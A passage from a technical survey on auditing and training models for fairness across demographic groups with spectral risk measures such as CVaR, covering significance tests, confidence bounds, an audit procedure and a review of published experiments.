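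Shrinkage pulls each group's measured loss towards the overall mean, and pulls harder when the group's estimate is noisier. If the true group losses have a standard deviation of τ, a standard rule keeps this fraction of a group's distance from the mean:

fraction kept = τ² / (τ² + standard error²)

Suppose τ is 0.04, the overall mean is 0.20 and a group has a measured loss of 0.40. With 400 people in the group and a standard error of about 0.02, shrinkage lowers the estimate to 0.36. With 25 people and a standard error of about 0.08, it lowers the estimate to 0.24. Shrinkage usually makes the estimates more accurate as a set, but it can almost erase the evidence that a model fails a small group. A developer who uses it should also publish the original figures.

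Disparity is simpler to correct when it is measured as a variance. Lum and colleagues prove that the expected variance of the measured group results equals the true variance plus the average sampling variance (0 + 0.0016 in the example), so one can estimate the average sampling variance and subtract it. A spectral deviation has no such fixed correction, because its bias shrinks as the real gaps grow.

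They also found that the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the test data, adds a second round of noise to the first. In the example, this would raise the average variance to about 0.0032, twice the amount already due to chance. Bootstrap intervals often miss the true value as a result. Their "double-corrected" estimator subtracts both rounds of noise. On the Adult data set of US census records, where some combinations of race and gender have fewer than 50 people, disparities were statistically significant with the usual estimators but not after the correction.

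### Could the disparity be chance?

A permutation test estimates how much deviation would appear if group membership made no difference. The developer randomly reassigns the group labels, keeping each group's size the same, and recalculates the deviation. After a few thousand repetitions, the p-value is the share of shuffles with a deviation at least as large as the measured one. In the example of ten groups, the shuffled deviations average about 0.02 and exceed 0.03 less than 5% of the time, so a measured deviation of 0.025 would be weak evidence of disparity.

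With the zero-one loss, this tests whether the groups have equal error rates. With other losses, it tests whether the groups have the same distribution of losses, so it can also reject when two groups have equal average losses but one group's losses vary more.

A single test of the overall deviation can easily miss a small group. Suppose a test sample of 1,000 people includes a group of ten with a true error rate of 0.60, and the rest are split equally among nine groups with true error rates of 0.20. Under the spectrum 2q, the small group adds only about 0.003 to the expected deviation, which is less than the usual variation between shuffles. A separate test of the small group at the 5% level would detect its higher error rate if the model made mistakes on at least five of the ten members, which would happen 83% of the time.

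But testing ten groups separately at the 5% level gives about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm when no group is worse off. The simplest correction is to test each group at the 0.5% level. The small group then needs seven mistakes out of ten to be flagged, and the chance of detecting its high error rate drops from 83% to 38%.

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* calculates how large a group must be for any result to count as evidence of a disadvantage. It compares the rate of favourable decisions inside and outside the group. If half the population gets an unfavourable decision, a group of ten needs at least nine such decisions to show a disadvantage at the 5% level. If 90% of the population does, the group needs at least 35 members, all with unfavourable decisions. The paper uses a standard large-sample test when at least 30 people inside the group and 30 outside it received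 each decision, and a Bayesian test otherwise. The Bayesian test uses a flat prior, which in effect adds one imaginary favourable and one imaginary unfavourable decision to each group.

For groups below these limits, a non-significant result is not evidence of fair treatment. Leaving these groups out of the report can further marginalise people who are already marginalised, as Lum and colleagues point out. The developer can instead list each group with its size and a wide interval, and say that its loss is unknown.

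### CVaR curves and Lorenz curves

The value of a spectral risk measure depends on the chosen spectrum, and readers of a report may prefer a different one. Fröhlich and Williamson therefore propose plotting CVaR at every level α, from the average loss on the left to the worst-group loss on the right. Readers can then see whether one model is at least as good as the other at every level or whether the curves cross, as those of Models A and B do.

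They also consider the Lorenz curve, which economists use to show income inequality. Applied to losses, the curve gives the share of the total loss that falls on the best-off fraction q of the population. Under perfect equality, it is a straight diagonal. With group losses, the best-off 80% bear 65% of the total loss under Model A and 75% under Model B, which leaves 35% and 25% for the worst-off fifth. The Gini coefficient is the area between the diagonal and the curve, divided by the area under the diagonal.

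Fröhlich and Williamson prefer CVaR curves to Lorenz curves for two reasons. The Lorenz curve ignores the level of loss, so doubling every group's loss would double every point on the CVaR curve but leave the Lorenz curve unchanged. The Lorenz curve is also easy to misread, because people at the bottom of a loss distribution are well off, unlike those at the bottom of an income distribution. However, one can draw the whole Lorenz curve even when losses have no upper limit and the CVaR curve goes to infinity. They recommend the Gini coefficient for summarising each of many repeated runs in a single number.

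The right end of a CVaR curve needs the most caution. In the sample of 1,000 people, CVaR at 0.95 depends on the 50 members of Group 4, and under Model A its standard error is about 0.07. An error band around the curve shows this uncertainty.

### Testing hundreds or thousands of groups

When groups are defined by combining several attributes, there may be more groups than people in the test data. Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing*, study whether an auditor can still detect disparity. For each group they take the absolute gap between its average result and the overall average, so being better off than average counts the same as being equally worse off. They compare a test of whether the largest gap is zero or at least ε with a test of whether the CVaR of the gaps is zero or at least ε.

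For G groups of equal weight, any reliable test of the largest gap needs a number of independent random samples proportional to G/ε². If α and ε stay fixed, the CVaR test needs a number that grows only with √G, and no test using such samples can improve on that rate. Going from 10 to 20 yes-or-no attributes raises the number of groups from about a thousand to about a million, so the required sample grows about a thousandfold for the largest gap but only about 32-fold for CVaR.

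The CVaR test estimates the variance between groups from pairs of people in the same group, without estimating each group's result, so it can work with fewer samples than the number of groups, G. As in the birthday problem, these pairs start to appear at a sample size of about √G. Multiplying two different people's outcomes also avoids the upward bias. If a group has 20 errors among 100 people, squaring the error rate gives 0.0400, but the share of pairs in which both predictions are wrong is (20 × 19)/(100 × 99) = 0.0384. The difference of 0.0016 is the sampling variance that Lum and colleagues subtract.

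If the CVaR of the gaps is at least ε, the variance between groups must be at least (1 − α)ε². The test reports a disparity when its estimate of the variance exceeds half this lower bound. For α = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the cut-off is 0.0005.

An auditor who can choose whom to sample may do even better by picking groups at random and drawing two people from each. The required sample size then doesn't depend on the number of groups, provided that every group has a very small weight and the auditor can find two members of any group. The sample size needed for the theoretical guarantee is proportional to 1/(ε⁴(1 − α)²), which is a million for α = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, before multiplying by an unknown constant. In simulations with 1,024 equal groups, however, this method made almost no errors with 100 samples, and no other method did as well with 1,500. But the simulated disparity was very large, with positive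 prediction rates of 0.05 in a fifth of the groups and 0.5 in the rest.

Testing the CVaR takes fewer samples because it guarantees less. Suppose one of 100 equal groups has an error rate of 0.90 and the others have 0.10. The largest gap is 0.79, but the CVaR of the gaps at level 0.9 is only 0.086, so a test with ε = 0.1 is not guaranteed to detect it. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that their method may overlook rare groups. But testing the largest gap reliably may be impossible. Their lower bound implies that with 50,000 samples, 18 yes-or-no attributes and ε = 0.1, any test of the largest gap has an error probability above 45%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

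Their theorems cover only CVaR with outcomes of 0 or 1. The variance statistic can also work for other spectra, because a spectral deviation is at most the standard deviation of the group losses times the standard deviation of w(q). For the spectrum 2q, the standard deviation of w(q) is 1/√3, so a deviation of D implies a variance of at least 3D². An auditor could check for a deviation of 0.02 by testing whether the variance is zero or at least 0.0012.

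### Bounds on the size of a disparity

A regulator may want an upper limit on the disparity rather than the yes-or-no answer of a hypothesis test. *Distribution-Free Statistical Dispersion Control for Societal Applications* (Deng, Zollo and colleagues, 2023) provides such limits without assuming a particular distribution of losses. Its method calculates a band that contains the whole distribution with a chosen probability, such as 95%, and then finds the highest value of the measure that the band allows.

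Their method covers any non-negative weighting of quantiles, including every spectral measure of individual losses. It also covers the Gini coefficient and differences between groups. For group losses, they explicitly discuss Williamson and Menon's CVaR deviation. Bounds for other spectra follow from monotonicity, because if every group's true loss is below its upper limit, the spectral measure of the true losses is below that of the limits.

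These limits can be loose, though their margin above the measured error rates shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. In the example of ten groups of 100, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard distribution-free result, puts each group's upper limit 0.163 above its measured error rate if all ten limits are to hold together with 95% probability. The upper limit for any spectral measure then exceeds its measured value by the same margin. With 10,000 people per group, the margin would be 0.016.

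Deng and colleagues get tighter limits by optimising the band for the chosen measure. They tested this on a classifier of toxic online comments, with four groups defined by the race and gender that the comments mention. With 100 comments per group, the limit on the average group loss was 0.327, compared with a measured value of 0.204. Optimisation also cut the limit on the largest difference between group medians from 0.075 to 0.016. The guarantee holds only if future data come from the same distribution as the test data and the developer chooses from a limited set of models (50 in this experiment).

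PAC-Bayesian bounds can instead use the data that trained the model. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) The developer fixes a distribution over possible models in advance, and the bound becomes looser the further training moves away from it. Atbir, Cherfaoui and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures*, extend this approach to risk measures over subgroups. Converted to a tail of size 1 − α, one of their bounds is:

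true value ≤ measured value + √( Σ p_s · (K + ln(2n√m_s / δ)) / (2(1 − α)m_s) )

Here K measures how far training moved the model, n is the number of groups, m_s is the number of training examples in group s, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. Losses must lie between 0 and 1, and every group must appear in the data. In the running example, with four groups, 10,000 people, α = 0.8 and δ = 0.05, the added term is 0.094 even if K is zero. Model A's CVaR at that α is only 0.0675 higher than Model B's, so the bound could not establish which model is better.

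The result covers CVaR and a related family that also limits how far the group weights may move overall from the population shares. Atbir and colleagues don't state it for general spectra, but their proof relies only on the cap of 1/(1 − α) on each group's per-person weight. It should therefore also work for any bounded spectrum, with w(1) replacing that cap. For the spectrum 2q, the added term would be 0.059.

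They also trained neural networks to minimise the bound directly, on four data sets with very unequal class sizes. Their groups were the classes to be predicted, so the experiments don't test demographic fairness. In the notation used here, the bound was tightest when α was close to zero, which makes CVaR nearly the ordinary average. A developer therefore can't choose α by looking for the smallest bound.

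### An audit procedure

1. Fix the loss, the groups, their population shares and the spectrum before looking at any results, and decide how large a deviation would matter.
2. Use data that played no part in training or tuning. Count the people who enter each group's loss, which for a false-negative rate means only those whose true outcome is positive. Collect more data for groups that are too small to show a disparity.
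3. Check where the group labels came from. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) examined a method that infers race and ethnicity. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, its accuracy was 0.61 and 0.77 for the two smallest groups and above 0.9 for the others.
4. Report every group's loss, size and interval, including the groups with too little data for a conclusion.
5. Calculate the spectral measure and its deviation, and plot the CVaR curve with a band.
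6. Shuffle the group labels to see how much deviation chance alone produces, and compare the ordinary estimate with one from split samples.
7. Test groups separately, correcting for the number of tests. If a group looks badly served, confirm the result on new data before changing the model.

Several signs suggest that a disparity is mostly noise. One is that the measured deviation is close to the average deviation after shuffling group labels, or nearly disappears when the sample is split. Another is that it keeps falling in proportion to 1/√n as the sample grows, whereas a real disparity settles at a positive value. A third is that the smallest groups appear among both the best-off and the worst-off. A fourth is that a different group comes out worst in each half of the data. With ten groups of equal size and no real differences, the same group would come last in both halves only about one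 time in ten.

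## What the experiments have found

Few researchers have trained models on a risk measure of group losses, and even fewer have used groups of people. The experiments mostly found smaller gaps between groups, with modest downsides, but the evidence is limited despite the many tables and plots.

### The first test: two genders and CVaR

Williamson and Menon trained linear classifiers on two data sets. One was a synthetic set with two features, taken from Michele Donini and colleagues. The other was Adult, a set of US census records. The task on Adult is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and the groups were men and women. They tried CVaR at nine levels, from 0.1 to 0.9, over 100 random splits that used 80% of the data for training. They compared it with a support vector machine (SVM), which is a standard linear classifier with no fairness term, and with fair-ERM, Donini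 and colleagues' method, which minimises average loss under a fairness constraint.

Williamson and Menon measured accuracy by the balanced error, which averages the error rates for people with positive and negative outcomes. They measured fairness by the gap between groups in true-positive rate, the share of a group's members with a positive outcome whom the model correctly identifies. As α rose, the balanced error rose and the gap shrank. Training only pushed the groups' squared hinge losses closer together, so the smaller gap shows that some of the benefit carried over to a measure that was not in the objective. They present these results as curves and do not state the size of either change. They also compare CVaR with the two baselines on a single split and judge it generally competitive with fair-ERM.

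The nine levels of α give only five different objectives. Williamson and Menon's finite-sample formula weights groups equally, so with two groups the worse-off one has a weight of 0.5/(1 − α), up to a maximum of 1. The weight is 0.56, 0.63, 0.71 and 0.83 at the first four levels. From 0.5 upwards it is 1, so the last five levels are all plain worst-group training and the curves should be flat there. Williamson and Menon describe a general trend and don't mention a plateau. If their results keep changing beyond 0.5, the cause must be the optimiser or a departure from the printed formula. Weighting groups by population share would move the start of the plateau but not remove it. About a third of the people in Adult are women, so the plateau would start at roughly 0.67 if women had the higher loss and 0.33 if men did.

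### Digits, wines and oil spills

Fröhlich and Williamson tested more measures, but did not apply them to groups of people. They used CVaR at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and four mixtures of the mean and CVaR at 0.7, with the mean weighted from 20% to 80%. They ran each measure 50 times and used all the data in every training step, which avoids the bias from small batches.

The first task was to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST data set, with the ten digits as the groups. The researchers made the training data uneven, with 5,000 images of the most common digit and 826 of the rarest, and changed which digit was rare from run to run. The test data had roughly equal numbers of each digit. The risk measures made accuracy more even across digits, as measured by the Gini coefficient. They also raised average accuracy, though all the averages were within about three percentage points of each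 other.

Average accuracy rose because the risk measures moved the rare digits' weights towards their shares of the test data. In training, the rarest digit had 3.5% of the weight and the most common had 21%, while in testing each had about 10%. Rare digits tend to have high losses, so a risk measure gives them more weight. CVaR at 0.6, for example, raises the rarest digit's weight to 8.7% if that digit falls wholly within the tail. A developer who knew the test shares could have set every digit's weight to 10% from the start, and Fröhlich and Williamson did not compare their measures with this simpler fix. Their result does support using a risk measure when the future mix of groups is unknown.

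The second task was to predict wine quality scores from chemical properties, with red and white wines as the two groups. Fröhlich and Williamson trained on 1,279 wines of each colour, but predictions were still worse for white wine. The risk measures narrowed the difference in error between the groups and slightly raised the average error. As in the Adult experiment, CVaR at 0.6 and at 0.8 are the same objective here because there are two groups of equal size.

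Fröhlich and Williamson used the Adult census dataset, but only to test risk measures on individual losses. They compressed images and census records and found that moderate settings reduced the largest losses with almost no increase in the average loss, while CVaR at 0.8 clearly increased the average.

Atbir and colleagues also used outcome classes as groups, in four data sets that included oil spills and mammograms. In the mammography data, 98% of the examples belong to one class. CVaR training moved the classes' error rates closer together or further apart, depending on the data set and the level. Each setting had only three random splits, so some of that variation may be chance. Treating each class as a group gave better F-scores (a measure of classification quality) than treating each example as its own group, which is some evidence for averaging within groups first.

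Part of the irregular pattern may come from the small classes. In the oil-spill data, 4% of the examples are spills. A CVaR that averages over the worst-off half of the data can give spills at most 8% of the weight, so moderate CVaR levels do little to protect them.

Some papers that cite Williamson and Menon apply CVaR differently. *Quantile Risk Control* (2022) computes it separately within two groups of nursery-school applicants, defined by family finances. This protects the worst-served people within each group but does not compare the groups.

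### Sex, race and their combinations

Darinka Dentcheva and Xiangyu Tian ran the largest demographic tests. Their method divides people by true outcome, then compares groups within each outcome, much like the equalised-odds version of the spectral measure. It adds to the mean loss κ times the average amount by which group losses exceed that mean. With two groups and κ = 1, the result equals the spectral measure with w(q) = 2q.

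In 2025, Dentcheva and Tian used a survey of 1,885 people, divided into two groups by gender, to predict who had taken a drug in the past year. They flipped the recorded gender of 20% of the people in the training and validation data. They measured fairness by dividing the lower of the two groups' true-positive rates by the higher, so 1 means equality. Over 20 runs, the average ratio was 0.896 for their method, 0.788 for an SVM and 0.869 for a rival classifier built to be both robust and fair. The improvement over the SVM is large compared with the variation between runs. The lead over the rival is only about 1.4 standard errors if the runs are treated as independent, and Dentcheva and Tian acknowledge that the confidence intervals overlap heavily.

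In 2026, Dentcheva and Tian moved to larger data sets and more groups, with 100 runs for each comparison. On Adult, they sampled 20,000 people per run. They also trained models to predict who has public health insurance, using 20,000 Californians from ACSPublicCoverage, a set of census survey records. They tested these models on 5,000 people from each of eight states. They compared their approach with an SVM, fair-ERM and two other methods that constrain the disparity between groups. They reported the best configuration of each of these methods but kept their own settings fixed, which should if anything favour the other methods.

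With more than two groups, the ratio is the lowest true-positive rate divided by the highest. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases the model finds.

| Data and groups | Ratio, SVM | Ratio, best rival with a fairness constraint | Ratio, Dentcheva and Tian | F1, SVM | F1, Dentcheva and Tian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, 2 sexes | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.781 | 0.787 |
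| Adult, 3 racial groups | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.781 | 0.789 |
| Insurance, 2 sexes | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.670 | 0.668 |
| Insurance, 5 racial groups | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.670 | 0.669 |
| Insurance, 10 combinations of sex and race | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.670 | 0.669 |

On Adult with two sexes, their method was statistically indistinguishable from the best rival, which limits the covariance between sex and the classifier's score. It was ahead in the other four comparisons. It also coped well with bad group labels. When 20% of the sex labels in Adult's training data were wrong, its ratio fell only from 0.953 to 0.946, while that of a rival with an explicit equal-opportunity constraint fell from 0.939 to 0.903. (The insurance results for ten groups include fair-ERM, although Dentcheva and Tian describe it as a method for two groups only.)

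They also checked whether making treatment more even between groups made it less even within them, which is the worry about treating members as interchangeable. They used an index that splits inequality into a between-group part and a within-group part. Compared with the SVM, their method lowered the within-group part by 3% to 6% on Adult and by 10% to 11% on the insurance data, while the competing methods with fairness constraints raised it slightly. This is reassuring, but their method gives a little extra weight to people with high losses within each group, so the result may not carry over to a measure that uses plain group averages, which treat members as fully interchangeable.

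### How much the comparison between groups contributed

Dentcheva and Tian apply a risk measure at three levels: to individuals within a group, to groups within an outcome, and to the two outcomes. Only the middle level compares demographic groups. To separate the levels' effects, they varied one level's κ at a time over 20 runs.

On Adult, raising the middle level's κ from 0 to 1 increased the ratio from 0.851 to 0.950 for sex and from 0.764 to 0.839 for race, with almost no change in F1. This is the clearest evidence that a risk measure over demographic groups works as intended.

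On the insurance data, the same change had almost no effect on fairness. The improvement came from the outer level, which compares people with and without public insurance and doesn't use sex or race. Raising its κ from 0 to 1 cut the Gini coefficient of the five racial groups' true-positive rates from 0.031 to 0.014.

Sampling noise is a possible explanation. In California, the share of people with public insurance ranged only from 36% to 39% across the ten groups, so there was little disparity for a fairness method to remove. Dentcheva and Tian checked whether the groups' true-positive rates were equal, using a test that a perfectly fair classifier would fail about 5% of the time. With ten groups, the SVM failed 8.0% of the tests and their method failed 6.4%. Much of the gap between the SVM's ratio of 0.56 and perfect equality must therefore come from chance variation in small groups.

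Chance variation has less effect on a ratio when the underlying rates are higher. Suppose a group has 30 test members with a positive outcome. Its measured true-positive rate has a standard error of 0.09 whether the true rate is 0.4 or 0.6, but that is 22% of the lower rate and 15% of the higher one. A method that found more positive cases in every group would therefore get a better ratio and a lower Gini coefficient even if the real gaps stayed the same. Giving more weight to an outcome that the model predicts badly can have this effect, as can giving both outcomes equal weight in an SVM. Williamson and Menon weighted the outcomes equally for every method they tested, which rules out this explanation for their results.

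### The price in average performance

The measured losses in F1 are small. In the drug survey, Dentcheva and Tian's method had an F1 of 0.810, against 0.815 for the SVM. Their 2026 results show slightly higher F1 on Adult and slightly lower average F1 on the insurance data, with larger differences between states. With ten groups, F1 rose from 0.627 to 0.651 in California but fell from 0.675 to 0.640 in Texas, and it also fell in Florida and Georgia.

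F1 can rise while average loss gets worse. Suppose 250 of 1,000 people have a positive outcome. One model finds 130 of them and raises 60 false alarms, so it makes 180 mistakes and has an F1 of 0.59. Another finds 170 and raises 110 false alarms, so it makes 190 mistakes and has an F1 of 0.64. A spectral objective allows a higher average training loss in exchange for less spread between groups, so the natural figure to report is the rise in average loss on new data. None of the demographic experiments gives this rise as a number. Williamson and Menon come closest by plotting the overall error rate and the average squared hinge loss, which generally get worse as α rises.

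### Which spectra the experiments covered

| Experiment | Groups | Measure applied to the groups |
|---|---|---|
| Williamson and Menon, Adult | 2 genders | CVaR |
| Fröhlich and Williamson, digits | 10 digits | CVaR, and mixtures with the mean |
| Fröhlich and Williamson, wine | 2 colours | CVaR, and mixtures with the mean |
| Atbir and colleagues | 2 to 5 outcome classes | CVaR |
| Dentcheva and Tian, 2025 | 2 genders | Mean plus a multiple of the Gini deviation |
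| Dentcheva and Tian, 2026 | 2 sexes | Spectrum 2q |
| Dentcheva and Tian, 2026 | 3, 5 and 10 groups by race, or by race and sex | Dutch risk measure |

Dentcheva and Tian have tested a spectrum other than CVaR on demographic groups, but they tested its strict form with only two groups, where the spectrum's shape doesn't matter. Only Fröhlich and Williamson have tested such a spectrum on more than two groups, and they used data on digits rather than people.

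For the last row of the table, Dentcheva and Tian define a measure that, with κ = 1, is the Dutch risk measure, which is coherent but not spectral. They treat it as equal to a second formula, which penalises the gap between every pair of groups. If each pair is counted once, the second formula is the spectral risk measure with spectrum 2q, and the two agree for two groups but not in general. If the experiments used the measure as defined, the results for three, five and ten groups support a measure that is closely related to spectral risk measures but is not one of them.

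Developers can also apply such measures after training. Monteiro Paes and colleagues mention a technique by Alexander Soen and colleagues that adjusts a finished model's predictions to reduce the CVaR measure of disparity.

### Language models trained on human preferences

Developers often adjust a language model using people's choices between pairs of answers. The usual objective averages over all these people, so a small group with different preferences has little influence. The argument for replacing the outer average applies here too.

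The best-known alternatives focus on the worst-served group. Group Robust Preference Optimization (Ramesh et al., 2024) gradually raises the weights of groups with high losses, as group DRO does. In tests on international opinion surveys, with groups defined by country, it improved results for the worst-served groups and made losses more even. MaxMin-RLHF (Chakraborty et al., 2024) learns several sets of preferences from the data and trains the model to do as well as possible for the group it satisfies least. Its groups are people with similar preferences, who may not share a demographic characteristic.

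Both methods are limiting cases of the spectral family, applied to preferences instead of prediction errors. Their experiments show that group-level weighting is practical for language models, but don't test whether a gentler spectrum would give a better compromise. STaR-DRO, the 2026 method for classifying clinical messages, uses gentler weights, but its groups are types of message rather than demographic groups.

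### Simpler rivals

The demographic experiments compare spectral measures mainly with linear classifiers, with or without fairness constraints. They don't include fixed group weights or tree ensembles, which combine many decision trees and are often the strongest choice for tabular data such as census records. Developers therefore can't tell from these experiments whether a spectral measure beats those easier options.

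Studies of related methods give reason for caution. In 2022, Josh Gardner and colleagues compared more than 340,000 model configurations on eight tabular data sets. They found that tree ensembles performed well on subgroups, even compared with methods designed for robustness or fairness, and were less sensitive to tuning. In 2021, Badr Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found that balancing the groups or outcomes, by reweighting or discarding data, matched the worst-group accuracy of more elaborate methods on common benchmarks. Neither study tested the full spectral family, but a spectral method's gain over a linear SVM may be smaller than the gain from switching to a better type of model.

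Spectral risk measures are harder to compare with worst-group training, because the two-group experiments include it as CVaR at high levels but not as a separate baseline. The results for lower levels and mixtures show that intermediate trade-offs exist. An experiment would need at least three demographic groups and the same tuning effort for every method to show that the shape of the spectrum is worth choosing. Tree ensembles could be used on both sides of such a comparison, because many of them accept a weight for each person, and a developer could recalculate the spectral weights during training.
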